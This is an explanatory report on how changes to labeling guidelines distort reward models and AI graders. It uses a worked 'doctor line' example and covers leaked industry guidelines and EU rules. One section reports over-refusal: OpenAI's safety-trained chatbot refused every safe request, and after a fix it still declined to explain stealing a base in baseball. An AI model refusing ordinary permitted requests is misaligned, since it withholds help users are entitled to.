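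Errors also do more damage on some pairs than on others. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and trained two fairly small reward models on the result. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% that were clearest left it largely intact. Labelers mostly ask for clarifications about close calls, so the resulting rule changes mostly affect the pairs where errors do the most damage. The test was harsher than a typical rule change, though, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas the old labels in the doctor example are evenly split.

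The usual quality check, accuracy at picking the preferred answer, can miss the damage done by wrong labels. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving once about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

In the doctor example, accuracy doesn't measure how much the reward model favors the doctor line. If two answers are otherwise equal, the model scores the one with the line higher whether the bonus is 0.75 or 2.94, so its accuracy is the same. A lab should therefore measure the bonus directly, by having the reward model score a few hundred pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include the line. This requires no new human judgments.

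Some systematic labeling errors matter little. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings of how much better one answer was than another. Consistently shifting the rating scale barely changed the models' benchmark scores, but the average score fell from 0.804 when 25% of labels were replaced at random to 0.757 when 50% were. A shifted scale probably does little harm because, unlike a rule such as the doctor rule, it mostly preserves which answer is rated better.

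### Two OpenAI projects

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the instructions for InstructGPT's labelers "evolved over the course of the project", partly because the researchers came to understand better what they wanted to measure. For example, they stopped asking whether an output was potentially harmful, because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use it. Instead, they asked more specific questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group. Because the questions changed, some prompts lack answers to some of them.

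The researchers deliberately had labelers put helpfulness first in training, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they had not settled when a model should refuse a request and worried that it might learn to refuse innocent ones. They left the question to later work and kept the training labels. As a result, a helpful but false answer could win a comparison in training but lose the same one in the evaluation.

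*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports problems with labels that OpenAI collected for safety training. When ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers cite this as an example of annotators relying on their own assumptions when instructions are underspecified. They add that fixing such problems often means relabeling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive.

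A gap in the instructions caused a worse problem in the same project. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt, but had not said how many safe requests should include a refusal among the answers. Only a third of the safe requests had one. High-ranked refusals therefore outnumbered low-ranked ones three to one, and the first chatbot trained on this data refused every safe request in the test set, although safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished.

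They repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. Nobody had to compare the answers again, because a refusal of a safe request should obviously rank lower. The model trained on the repaired data was better but still too cautious. For example, it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

Mu and colleagues also trained a model on outdated safety labels, and it refused many safe requests. The model trained on newer human labels was overcautious too, so the outdated rules may not be the cause.

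### Comparing the choices

The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) gives the strictest advice. It tells teams that change their guidelines late to correct all the data they have already annotated. In practice, teams often do less. For *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a dataset of news sentences marked for cause and effect, a curator picked out the earlier examples that a major change might affect and discussed them with all the annotators, and they changed 33 labels.

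The table compares the choices for the 100,000 labels in the doctor example. For weighting by date, it assumes that labelers produced 1,000 labels a day for 100 days and that each label's weight falls by 5% a day.

| Choice | Labels available for training | New judgments | Bonus learned | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100,000 | 0 | 0.75 | None |
| Drop all old labels | 40,000 | 0 | 2.94 | Version or date |
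| Drop only the affected old labels | 88,000 | 0 | 2.94 | Version or date, and the rule's scope |
| Relabel the affected old pairs | 100,000 | 12,000 | 2.94 | Version or date, and the rule's scope |
| Relabel all old pairs | 100,000 | 60,000 | 2.94 | Version or date |
| Weight by date | Equivalent to about 39,000 | 0 | 2.14 | Date |
| Give the reward model the version | 100,000 | 0 | 2.94 for the current version | Version on every label |

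Dropping every old label wastes 48,000 judgments that the rule doesn't affect. Dropping only the affected ones requires no new labeling, and the 8,000 affected pairs that remain are enough to estimate the average bonus to within about 0.1. With only 100 such pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.9, and relabeling would be worth paying for. The lab should also check which subjects the dropped labels cover. If most of its questions about chest pain came early, dropping them leaves the reward model little data on that subject. OpenAI's refusals show how much a small imbalance can matter.

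Relabeling 12,000 judgments at three minutes each takes 600 hours, or a quarter of a week for 60 full-time labelers. Relabeling 60,000 takes 3,000 hours, or a week and a quarter for the same team.

Rechecking only the 6,000 old pairs in which the doctor line lost would halve the smaller figure but introduce a new bias. The other old pairs already agree with the rule, but labelers who follow it still reject the doctor line 5% of the time, for instance when an ambulance is already on its way. Rechecking only the losses misses those exceptions among the old wins, which raises the bonus to about 3.3. Relabeling a random half of the affected pairs and dropping the other half costs the same and avoids this bias.

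Some changes need no new judgment. Dao and colleagues moved terms such as "FLAIR" and "T1-weighted" from the category for imaging tests to one for imaging sequences, which software could do by searching for the terms. An AI model can also relabel pairs under a written rule. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on such labels usually did better on safety tests than those trained on the original human labels.

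**Weighting by date.** Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each pair's penalty in training by a factor that shrinks with its age:

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

T is the present, t is when the labeler made the choice, and γ is a number below 1. The researchers simulated changing preferences, for example by having one reward model label the early data and another label the later data. Their method did better than methods that ignore time, and it matched ordinary training when preferences stayed the same.

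The method suits gradual changes that nobody can date or describe, but it works poorly for a known rule. In the doctor example, setting γ to 0.95 discounts the four-fifths of labels that the rule never affected, and the bonus is still 2.14. The method also treats the newest labels as the best. If a team lead posted a bad rule last week, weighting by date would give that team's mistakes more influence than any labels the lab had collected before.

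The lab can add a line such as "guidelines 1.1.0" to each prompt in the training data to show which version of the guidelines the label was made under. A reward model could then learn a bonus of 0 for the old version and 2.94 for the new one, while using all 100,000 labels to learn everything else. During reinforcement learning, the lab would always supply the current version. Mu and colleagues describe a related design in DeepMind's Sparrow, in which a second reward model took a rule as part of its input and looked for violations.

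Training doesn't guarantee that the reward model will use the version line, so the lab has to check on minimal pairs that changing the version changes the bonus. The version tags also have to be correct. Labelers take time to adopt a ruling, so some labels tagged with the new version may still follow the old rule. If 10% of them do, the bonus for that version is 2.25.

### What missing records cost

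To use the options that take the least work, a lab needs to know which labels predate the rule and which pairs the rule covers. The table shows how many pairs a lab would have to relabel if it lacked either piece of information.

| | Knows which pairs the rule covers | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which labels are old | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Doesn't know | 20,000 | 100,000 |

If the labels have no dates or versions, the lab can still search for the doctor line, but it can't separate the 12,000 old labels from the 8,000 new ones. That means it can't drop the old labels, weight them by date or give the reward model each label's version as an input. If the lab has dates but only a vague memory that "the health rules changed", it may have to redo every label made before the change.

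Some projects record more than the guideline version. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators mark which guideline they applied to each item. If that guideline later changes, a lab can look up the labels that relied on it. This works less well for cases that no guideline settled, and it adds a step to every judgment.

### Labels from a rule the lab has withdrawn

In the fuller version of the example, one team had followed the original message for five weeks before ruling 12 limited the doctor rule to warning symptoms.

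In some pairs about minor ailments, the answer with the doctor line is less helpful. During those weeks, the affected team chose that answer 92% of the time and the other two teams chose it 15% of the time, for an average of 41% across the three teams. A reward model trained only on the other two teams' labels would score the worse answer 1.73 points lower than the better one. With all three teams' labels, it would score it only 0.38 points lower. If the starting model gave such answers 20% of the time and β were 0.5, training on the two teams' labels would reduce the share to below 1%, while training on all three teams' labels would leave it at around 10%. Including labels from other weeks would make this difference smaller.

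The lab can drop the affected team's labels on minor ailments from day 15 to about day 59, because the team did not fully abandon the old rule until then. It should also drop the team's labels on lasting symptoms from the same period, because they record the team lead's opinion and the lab wanted each labeler's own.

For warning symptoms, by contrast, the lab can keep the affected team's older labels, because that team was already following what became the ruling. It should drop or relabel the older labels from the other two teams, who chose the doctor line about half the time. Sorting labels this way depends on having stored each labeler's team. Without that record, the lab would have to discard or redo three times as many labels on minor ailments.

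### When mixing does no harm

According to *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020), earlier labels stay valid if a change only explains the existing guidelines, but a team has to review, fix or discard them if the change alters the rules.

That is a fair way to decide whether a labeler made a mistake, but it is not enough for deciding what to train on. The old labels on chest pain broke no rule, yet they still lower the bonus. The training decision depends more on whether labelers chose differently before and after the change. If they were already choosing the doctor line for chest pain 95% of the time, writing the rule down changes little, and the lab can safely mix the old and new labels.

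Mixing old and new labels is also harmless if the old ones can be converted to the new categories. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a review of how research papers describe their labeled data, changed its coding scheme partway through only where the earlier labels would remain compatible. Usually this meant merging several narrow categories into a broader one. Similarly, a project that collects preference labels can safely change its scale for how strongly a labeler prefers an answer if it trains only on which answer the labeler preferred.

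Small shifts may not be worth correcting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a win rate from 50% to 53% changes the score gap by about 0.12. With β at 0.5, that would raise the share of the chatbot's answers containing the doctor line from 20% to 24%. An increase of that size is a nuisance for a needless line about doctors, but it would be intolerable for a dangerous dose.

The effect of keeping the old labels also depends on the starting model. If the model already includes the doctor line in 98% of the relevant answers, both the mixed labels and the new ones raise that share above 99%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is also close to zero when the starting model almost never shows a behavior, but only if the bonus is modest. From a starting share of 0.1%, the mixed labels would raise the doctor line to about 0.5% of answers and the new labels to about 27%.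 A lab that wanted the chatbot to learn something it rarely does would lose most of the benefit by leaving the old labels in.

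## When AI models apply the guidelines

Much of the work described so far goes into teaching people a rule and checking whether they follow it. A lab could seemingly avoid this work by having an AI model judge the answers instead. A model grader gets the same written guidelines every time, with no clarifications from a team lead or chat room. If the lab changes a rule, the grader gets the new wording the same day.

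Replacing labelers with model graders removes the channels through which labelers share informal clarifications. In the doctor example, a grader given only the written guidelines could not have learned the team lead's rule. But it would still have to decide whether an answer that doesn't mention a doctor is "unsafe", which the guidelines leave open. Its decisions on such cases can change when someone edits the prompt, replaces an example or switches to a newer model, even if the guidelines stay the same.

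### How a model grader works

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, is a typical grader. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Older safety classifiers infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples, much as a reward model does, so a developer who changes the policy has to retrain them. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can instead edit the policy's text without retraining the model.

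To produce preference labels, a lab would put the guidelines in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, followed by the user's question, the two answers and an instruction on how to report the winner. Ordinary code then extracts the winner from the output:

$$v = g\big(f_\theta(R, E, x)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the verdict, $R$ is the policy, $E$ is everything else in the prompt, such as examples and formatting instructions, and $x$ is the question with its two answers. The model is $f$, with weights θ, and $g$ is the code that reads its output. A change to any of the other parts, not only the written policy, can change the verdict.

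A model can misapply a policy even when the prompt includes it. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that gave it several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model matched the reference label for every policy. With five policies and independent errors, that score would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that works directly from the policy.

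### One rule, several readings

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 chatbot answers complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68 to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more judges, was 0.42.

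Many of the disagreements came from gaps in the document. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a chatbot wrote one. The model o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible. The researchers had generated the questions to force conflicts between values, so the models would probably agree more often on ordinary questions.

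*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude. Five open models judged whether answers in 1,000 real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Full agreement among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, they would still fail to agree in about half of all cases. Some rules also had little to do with most conversations. For example, one rule required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the answer is about spreadsheet formulas.

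All five models tended to read rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule. A lab that replaces one model with another may therefore change which cases a rule covers. Telling every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, usually reduced disagreement.

Narrower questions leave less room for interpretation. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four models labeled 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law. The models judged separately whether each answer attempted the question, whether the documents supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule then turned these labels into preference pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other models' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

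### Changes that leave the policy alone

**Wording.** In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check 2,115 requests for music playlists against a moderation policy. They varied the policy's style but kept its content much the same. Overall accuracy was 78.9% with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with a more concise version. But the two versions produced different verdicts on some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed between categories.

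*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which rewriting a policy reversed a model's judgment. An AI agent had looked up and paraphrased material from a public health website. A DeepSeek model judged this safe in three identical runs, and again after the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. In another rewrite, they moved an exception about authorization to the front, and the model judged the same behavior unsafe because the agent had not verified that it was authorized. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

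Changing how a grader reports its verdict may also change the verdict. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), researchers told a grader to give its reasons before its verdict and to use a different output format. Its verdict stayed the same on 275 of 299 conversations (92%). Some of the other 24 verdicts might have changed on a rerun even without the new instructions.

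The code that reads a model's output can also contain rules. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of models debated which answer was better. If the software couldn't read a model's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. This rule wasn't in any policy, and the researchers couldn't tell how often the software had applied it because they hadn't saved the raw outputs.

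**Examples.** *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on whether to approve requests under written criteria, with three past cases in the prompt. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models shifted toward the recorded outcomes. Telling the DeepSeek model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. A lab that takes its grader's examples from the affected team's labels could therefore pass the doctor rule on to the grader without writing it down.

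Switching to a new model can change scores even when the rubric stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models gave 977 Brazilian practice essays scores out of 1,000 under a fixed rubric. Average scores shifted in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which scored the essays 133 points lower on average.

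A grader that becomes stricter by the same amount on every answer still picks the same winner in each preference pair, so a change in how it ranks answers is more serious. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same machine learning research proposals under the same rubric. Switching to the newer version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Scoring again with the same version also replaced some, but turnover was 12, 14 and 35 percentage points higher with the newer versions. One newer version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

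### Calibrating a grader against drifted labels

A lab usually checks an AI grader's labels against human labels and revises the prompt until the two agree more often. If the human labelers were following an unwritten rule, these revisions can make the grader follow it too.

Suppose the lab in the doctor example compares two prompts for the grader. The first contains only the guidelines. When only one answer in a pair refers the user to a doctor, the grader picks that answer half the time, regardless of which answer labelers chose. The second prompt adds a sentence saying that answers that refer users to a doctor are generally safer, and the grader then picks the answer with the referral every time. With either prompt, the grader's choices match the labelers' choices in 75% of all other pairs.

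| Labels used for the check | Agreement with the first prompt | Agreement with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Affected team, after day 15 | 70% | 79% |
| All three teams, after day 15 | 70% | 73% |

The second prompt looks better in both rows, so the lab would probably adopt it. But the policy owner chose the doctor line in only 3 of 30 pairs about minor ailments, so the lab would be turning a team lead's mistake into an official instruction and applying it to every pair.

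The added sentence would be visible in the prompt, but if the lab trains the grader on human judgments, the rule may exist only in the model's weights. OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching correct judgments from human experts. There is no evidence that those experts followed an unwritten rule, but if they did, reading the policy would not reveal it.

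Calibrating against good human labels can still correct a grader's scores. When Sunkavalli calibrated each model version against 100 human-scored essays, the 133-point drop shrank to almost nothing on average. But any problem in the human scores carries over to the corrected scores. Calibrating a preference grader against the policy owner's blind verdicts is therefore safer than using a large archive of labels from several periods.

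### Using models to find gaps in the guidelines

A labeler who can't decide between two answers may ask a question, which alerts the lab to a gap in the guidelines. An AI grader normally returns only a verdict. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, none of which happens automatically when a model applies a policy. A lab that replaces its labelers with a grader may therefore receive fewer questions even though its guidelines haven't improved.

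Disagreement between models can replace some of those questions. Rair and colleagues, for example, used it to find vague criteria. OpenAI described a related method in August 2023. Policy experts labeled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labeled the same set from the written policy without seeing their answers. The experts then examined the disagreements and clarified the policy where it was ambiguous.

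Zhang and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 questions that forced a choice between two values and compared the answers of 12 chatbots. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers failed the check on 1.1% of random questions and on 5.1% of questions where these models disagreed strongly. If very different answers all fail, the document may contain a contradiction. For example, assuming good intentions may favor giving a user information that a safety rule favors withholding. Sometimes very different answers all passed, which suggests that the document doesn't distinguish a good answer from a merely acceptable one.

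Models can also help rewrite the guidelines. In *Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs*, Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues (2025) used models to revise the instructions for WNUT-17, a dataset in which annotators mark names of people, places and other entities in noisy text. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.593 to 0.84, and the process was faster and cheaper than using crowd workers.

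A revision can increase agreement and still change a rule's meaning. He and colleagues reduced disagreement over one rule by about 90% by changing "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to "must not promote or condone" them. Most human reviewers saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a neutral answer about the history of slavery clearly satisfies the new wording and may not satisfy the old one. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

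Repeated revision can do more damage. In one test in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model spent four rounds revising a checklist for grading reports. The share of flawed reports that the checklist caught rose from 83% to 99%, but the share of correct reports that it passed fell from at least 97% to 6%. The same drop occurred with three different graders, so comparing graders would not have revealed the problem. Requiring each revision to pass a test on known cases before adoption largely prevented the drop.

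### Rerunning the same cases after every change

Software developers rerun old tests after each edit to check that everything still works, a practice called regression testing. A lab can do the same with a grader:

1. Keep a fixed set of pairs with the policy owner's verdict on each, and mark those the owner leaves to judgment.
2. Save the complete grader, including the prompt, examples, exact model version, settings and code that reads the output.
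3. Rerun the unchanged grader several times to see which verdicts flip by chance.
4. Before making a change, list the verdicts that it should flip.
5. Make one change and rerun the set. Read every verdict that flipped, and every verdict on the list that didn't.
6. Sort the flips into intended, unintended and chance, then accept, revise or drop the change.

The second step resembles what Palla and colleagues call a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to a prompt and the reason for it. The record also needs to include the exact model version, because a name such as "latest" can refer to different models over time. Saving the old verdicts matters too, because a provider may withdraw the model that produced them. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

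Graders differ greatly in how often they change a verdict by chance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of items over five runs of a test, while another gave different verdicts on 11 of 82 items when it judged them twice. At the second grader's rate, rerunning 500 cases with unchanged guidelines would flip about 67 verdicts, so 30 flips after an edit would not show that the edit had an effect. The lab should also show the grader each pair of answers in both orders. One of the stronger graders in the study by Yang and colleagues changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers switched places.

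Suppose the lab adds ruling 12 to its grader's prompt. The ruling tells labelers to prefer the doctor line for warning symptoms. The test set has 500 pairs, and the owner lists 20 about warning symptoms whose verdicts should flip. After the change, 30 verdicts flip. These numbers are invented.

| Verdicts that flipped | Number | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Warning symptoms: the grader now picks the doctor line, as the owner did | 16 | Intended |
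| Minor ailments: the grader now picks the doctor line, against the owner's verdict | 7 | Unintended |
| Legal questions: the grader now picks the answer that recommends a lawyer, against the owner's verdict | 3 | Unintended |
| Pairs that also flip when nothing has changed | 4 | Chance |

The change corrects 16 verdicts and makes 10 correct ones wrong. If the verdicts that flipped by chance cancel out and the old grader matched the owner on 420 pairs, the new one matches on 426, so accuracy rises from 84.0% to 85.2%. Someone who saw only that increase would adopt the change, but the grader now extends the doctor rule to lawyers and partly follows it for minor ailments, for which the lab had withdrawn it.

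In all four listed pairs that didn't flip, the user describes a sudden, severe headache, which the grader doesn't treat as a warning symptom. The owner adds this kind of headache to the list of symptoms, limits the ruling to health questions, includes the paper-cut example and runs the test again. Reading the 30 flips and these four pairs takes less than two hours at three minutes each.

The grader's written reasoning can help explain a flip, but it doesn't prove what caused it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. Minimal pairs are a more reliable way to test whether, for example, the grader now favors any mention of a professional.

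This kind of test can trace a changed label to a single edit, which anchor items can't do for human labelers. A person may remember an anchor item and can't unlearn a ruling. But as long as the model is still available, the lab can restore the old grader exactly and run the old and new versions on the same cases. It can also test an edit before it affects any training data. If the prompt and the model both need to change, the lab can test each change separately and then both together.

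The test can miss a rule that the grader already follows. A grader that learned the doctor rule from drifted labels will apply it both before and after an unrelated edit, so its verdicts won't change. To find such a rule, the lab has to compare all the verdicts with the owner's, not just those that changed. Hiding some cases from whoever edits the prompt also helps, because the edits may otherwise fit only the test set. For this reason, *RubricWorld* (2026), a system that revises rubrics automatically, uses separate answers to decide whether to accept each edit.

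A set of 500 cases can contain very few of a particular kind. If only 15 concern pregnancy and none of them flips, the change could still affect up to 18% of pregnancy cases, at 95% confidence. Like anchor items, the set also becomes outdated, so the lab has to keep adding recent pairs, each with a new verdict from the owner. The owner may apply different criteria than a year earlier, so some old pairs need a second blind verdict too.

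## Checking from outside whether the published rules are the ones applied

An outsider can read what a lab publishes about how its models should behave and can see how the models answer, but usually can't see the labelers' guidelines or the labels. The guidelines may differ from the published document, and the labels may differ from the guidelines.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec has dated versions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges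 that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

When OpenAI released the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024, it said that it intended the document as guidelines for researchers and data labelers. It had not yet used the Spec in that form, though parts came from documents it had used in training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a looser account, calling the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and saying that it leaves out some internal policy distinctions. So if an outsider finds labelers following a rule that isn't in the Spec, that doesn't show that OpenAI has broken a promise.

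In a comment under *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay about an earlier version of the Spec, a reader reports that an OpenAI researcher said informally that the public Spec is the full one, although training uses extra details. Other readers wanted a formal commitment. The assurance is secondhand, and the "extra details" could easily include informal clarifications given to labelers.

OpenAI was firmer about refusals, saying in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that one section of an earlier version was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. An outsider can test that by looking for refusals that fit none of the listed reasons. Such a refusal wouldn't show that labelers had an unwritten rule, because OpenAI gives several other reasons why a model may depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind an update or teach the model something unintended, or the model may give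 the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution, a long description of the values and behavior it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic calls it the final authority and says any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The company uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data and rank possible answers. Anthropic doesn't mention human labelers in the announcement, although it states elsewhere that people's ratings are part of its training data. It does mention more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, but doesn't reproduce them. A rule about telling users to see a doctor, if Anthropic has one, would probably be in the medical guidelines.

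Neither company's announcement includes the instructions labelers receive, but outsiders can still compare dated versions of the public rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the October changes line by line. One change turned the section on controlling side effects from a rule users can't override into one they can. Newsroom America, summarizing the announcement, reported only that OpenAI expanded this guidance. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted that it may make little practical difference. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases, the ones labelers would have to ask about.

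OpenAI also publishes tests of whether its models follow the Spec. A model grader checks each answer against the Spec, using a short rubric for each prompt. OpenAI says the Spec should be enough in theory, but that adding the rubric made grading more accurate. The tests measure the model's answers, and because labels are only one part of its training, a model can pass even if labelers followed other rules.

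### What leaked documents have shown

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a story that Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

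Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples and notes were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualizes minors. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to share the revised document, so the public learned about the revision from another leak. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider obtained the new guidelines contractors were reportedly using.

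Stone's defense separates the policies from the examples and notes. Contractors would have had little reason to separate them, because people use examples to work out what a policy means. If contractors followed the examples, they were applying a rule that Meta now says it never had.

The document can't show whether contractors followed it. It also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a labeler who had to choose between two acceptable answers could have rejected the worse one every time. Even if every contractor had followed the document exactly, their preference labels could still have trained the chatbots away from the behavior that caused the scandal.

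The leak shows that internal rules can be much more detailed than public ones, with distinctions that nobody could infer from a published list of values. The standards had separate entries for three similar requests for sexualized pictures of Taylor Swift. The chatbot was to refuse two of them outright, but it could answer the third with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

A month before the Meta story, Inc. reported on safety guidelines from the labeling vendor Surge AI. A vendor's document is weaker evidence about any particular chatbot because it doesn't show which clients asked for those rules or whether a client's own instructions replaced them.

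In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported on guidelines that the contractor GlobalLogic had sent that April to people who rate Google's AI answers. Under these guidelines, repeating hate speech or explicit material from a user's prompt was not a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't generated the material itself. Raters took this as a loosening of the rules. Google said its hate-speech policy had not changed.

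Either account could be true. Google's policy may always have allowed a model to repeat a user's words, in which case raters had been applying a stricter rule and the April document corrected it. Or the contractor may have loosened its instructions while Google's policy stayed the same. To find out, an investigator would need the earlier guidelines and ratings from before and after April of answers that repeat a user's words.

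A leaked document can show that someone wrote a rule down, and sometimes who approved it, but not that labelers read the rule or that a developer trained on the resulting labels. Leaks also give a skewed picture of the rules as a whole, because reporters pick the most shocking passages. A dull rule about telling users to see a doctor could affect far more labels and go unreported.

### What the law requires

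The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions labeling mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their annotation and labeling practices, and Annex IV requires their technical documentation to describe labeling procedures where relevant. The Act doesn't mention clarifications, so a provider might meet the documentation requirement by describing its guidelines and quality checks without listing any answers from a chat room. These duties usually don't apply to a general chatbot unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use.

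Providers of general-purpose models have a different list, in Annex XI. They have to document their training methods, their main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how they obtained, selected and curated their data. The list doesn't mention labeling procedures by name, though a regulator could reasonably argue that labelers' instructions are part of the training method. Providers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, not to the public. They have to publish a summary of their training content, but it covers the sources of the data rather than the rules for judging answers. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

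The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring, so anyone relying on those duties will need to check the amended text for the current date. None of these provisions gives the public a right to see guidelines or labels.

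### A test for an auditor

An auditor with access to the lab could check the rules as follows:

1. Pick a past week without warning, and draw a random sample of that week's preference pairs, with each labeler's team.
2. Collect the guidelines, training materials and ruling log in force that week from both the lab and its vendors, with edit histories.
3. Have people who never worked on the project judge the pairs from those documents alone, without seeing the labels. They pick a winner in each pair and note whether the documents settled it or they had to guess.
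4. Have other newcomers do the same using only the lab's published document.
5. Sort the mismatches by kind of case, team and direction.
6. Look for the cause of each pattern in the channels, and ask labelers about it.

The documents and labels have to come from the same week. If the auditor compared March labels with June guidelines, a change announced in April would look like an unwritten rule. Choosing a past week also stops the lab from tidying its log or warning its labelers.

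Suppose the auditor of the lab in the doctor example picks the week after the team lead's message and samples 200 pairs from each of the three teams. The newcomers pick the doctor line in half of the doctor-line pairs, and on work unaffected by the message they match the labels 75% of the time. The expected results are:

| Pairs | Number | Label differs from the newcomers' choice | Label picks the doctor line in those mismatches |
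|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-line pairs, affected team | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| Doctor-line pairs, other two teams | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| All other pairs | 480 | 120 | Not applicable |

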